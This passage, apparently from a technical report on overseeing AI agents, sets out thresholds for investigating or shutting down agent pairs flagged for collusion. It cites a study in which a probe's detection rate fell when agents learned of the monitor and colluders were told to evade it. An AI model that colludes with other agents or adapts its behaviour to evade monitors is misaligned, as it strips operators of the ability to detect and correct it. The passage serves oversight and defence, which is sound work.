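If missing a colluding pair is 100 times as bad as investigating an innocent one, an investigation is worthwhile once q exceeds about 1 percent. In the earlier example of ten colluding pairs among half a million, only 0.18 percent of the first alarms were true, so the operator should not yet investigate them individually. About 14 percent of the alarms that remained after one retest were true, which is well above the threshold, so the operator should read those pairs' records. Wrongly shutting agents down is more harmful than investigating them needlessly. If a missed case is only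 four times as bad as a wrongful shutdown, the threshold for a shutdown is 20 percent, and 14 percent is too low to justify one. Alarms caused by shared workload would lower q further.

Monitoring can also change the behaviour it is meant to detect. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, a probe's detection rate fell from 87 to 71 percent when the researchers told all agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, and to 55 percent when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss, so an operator who announces a new monitor should recalibrate it on honest activity recorded after the announcement.
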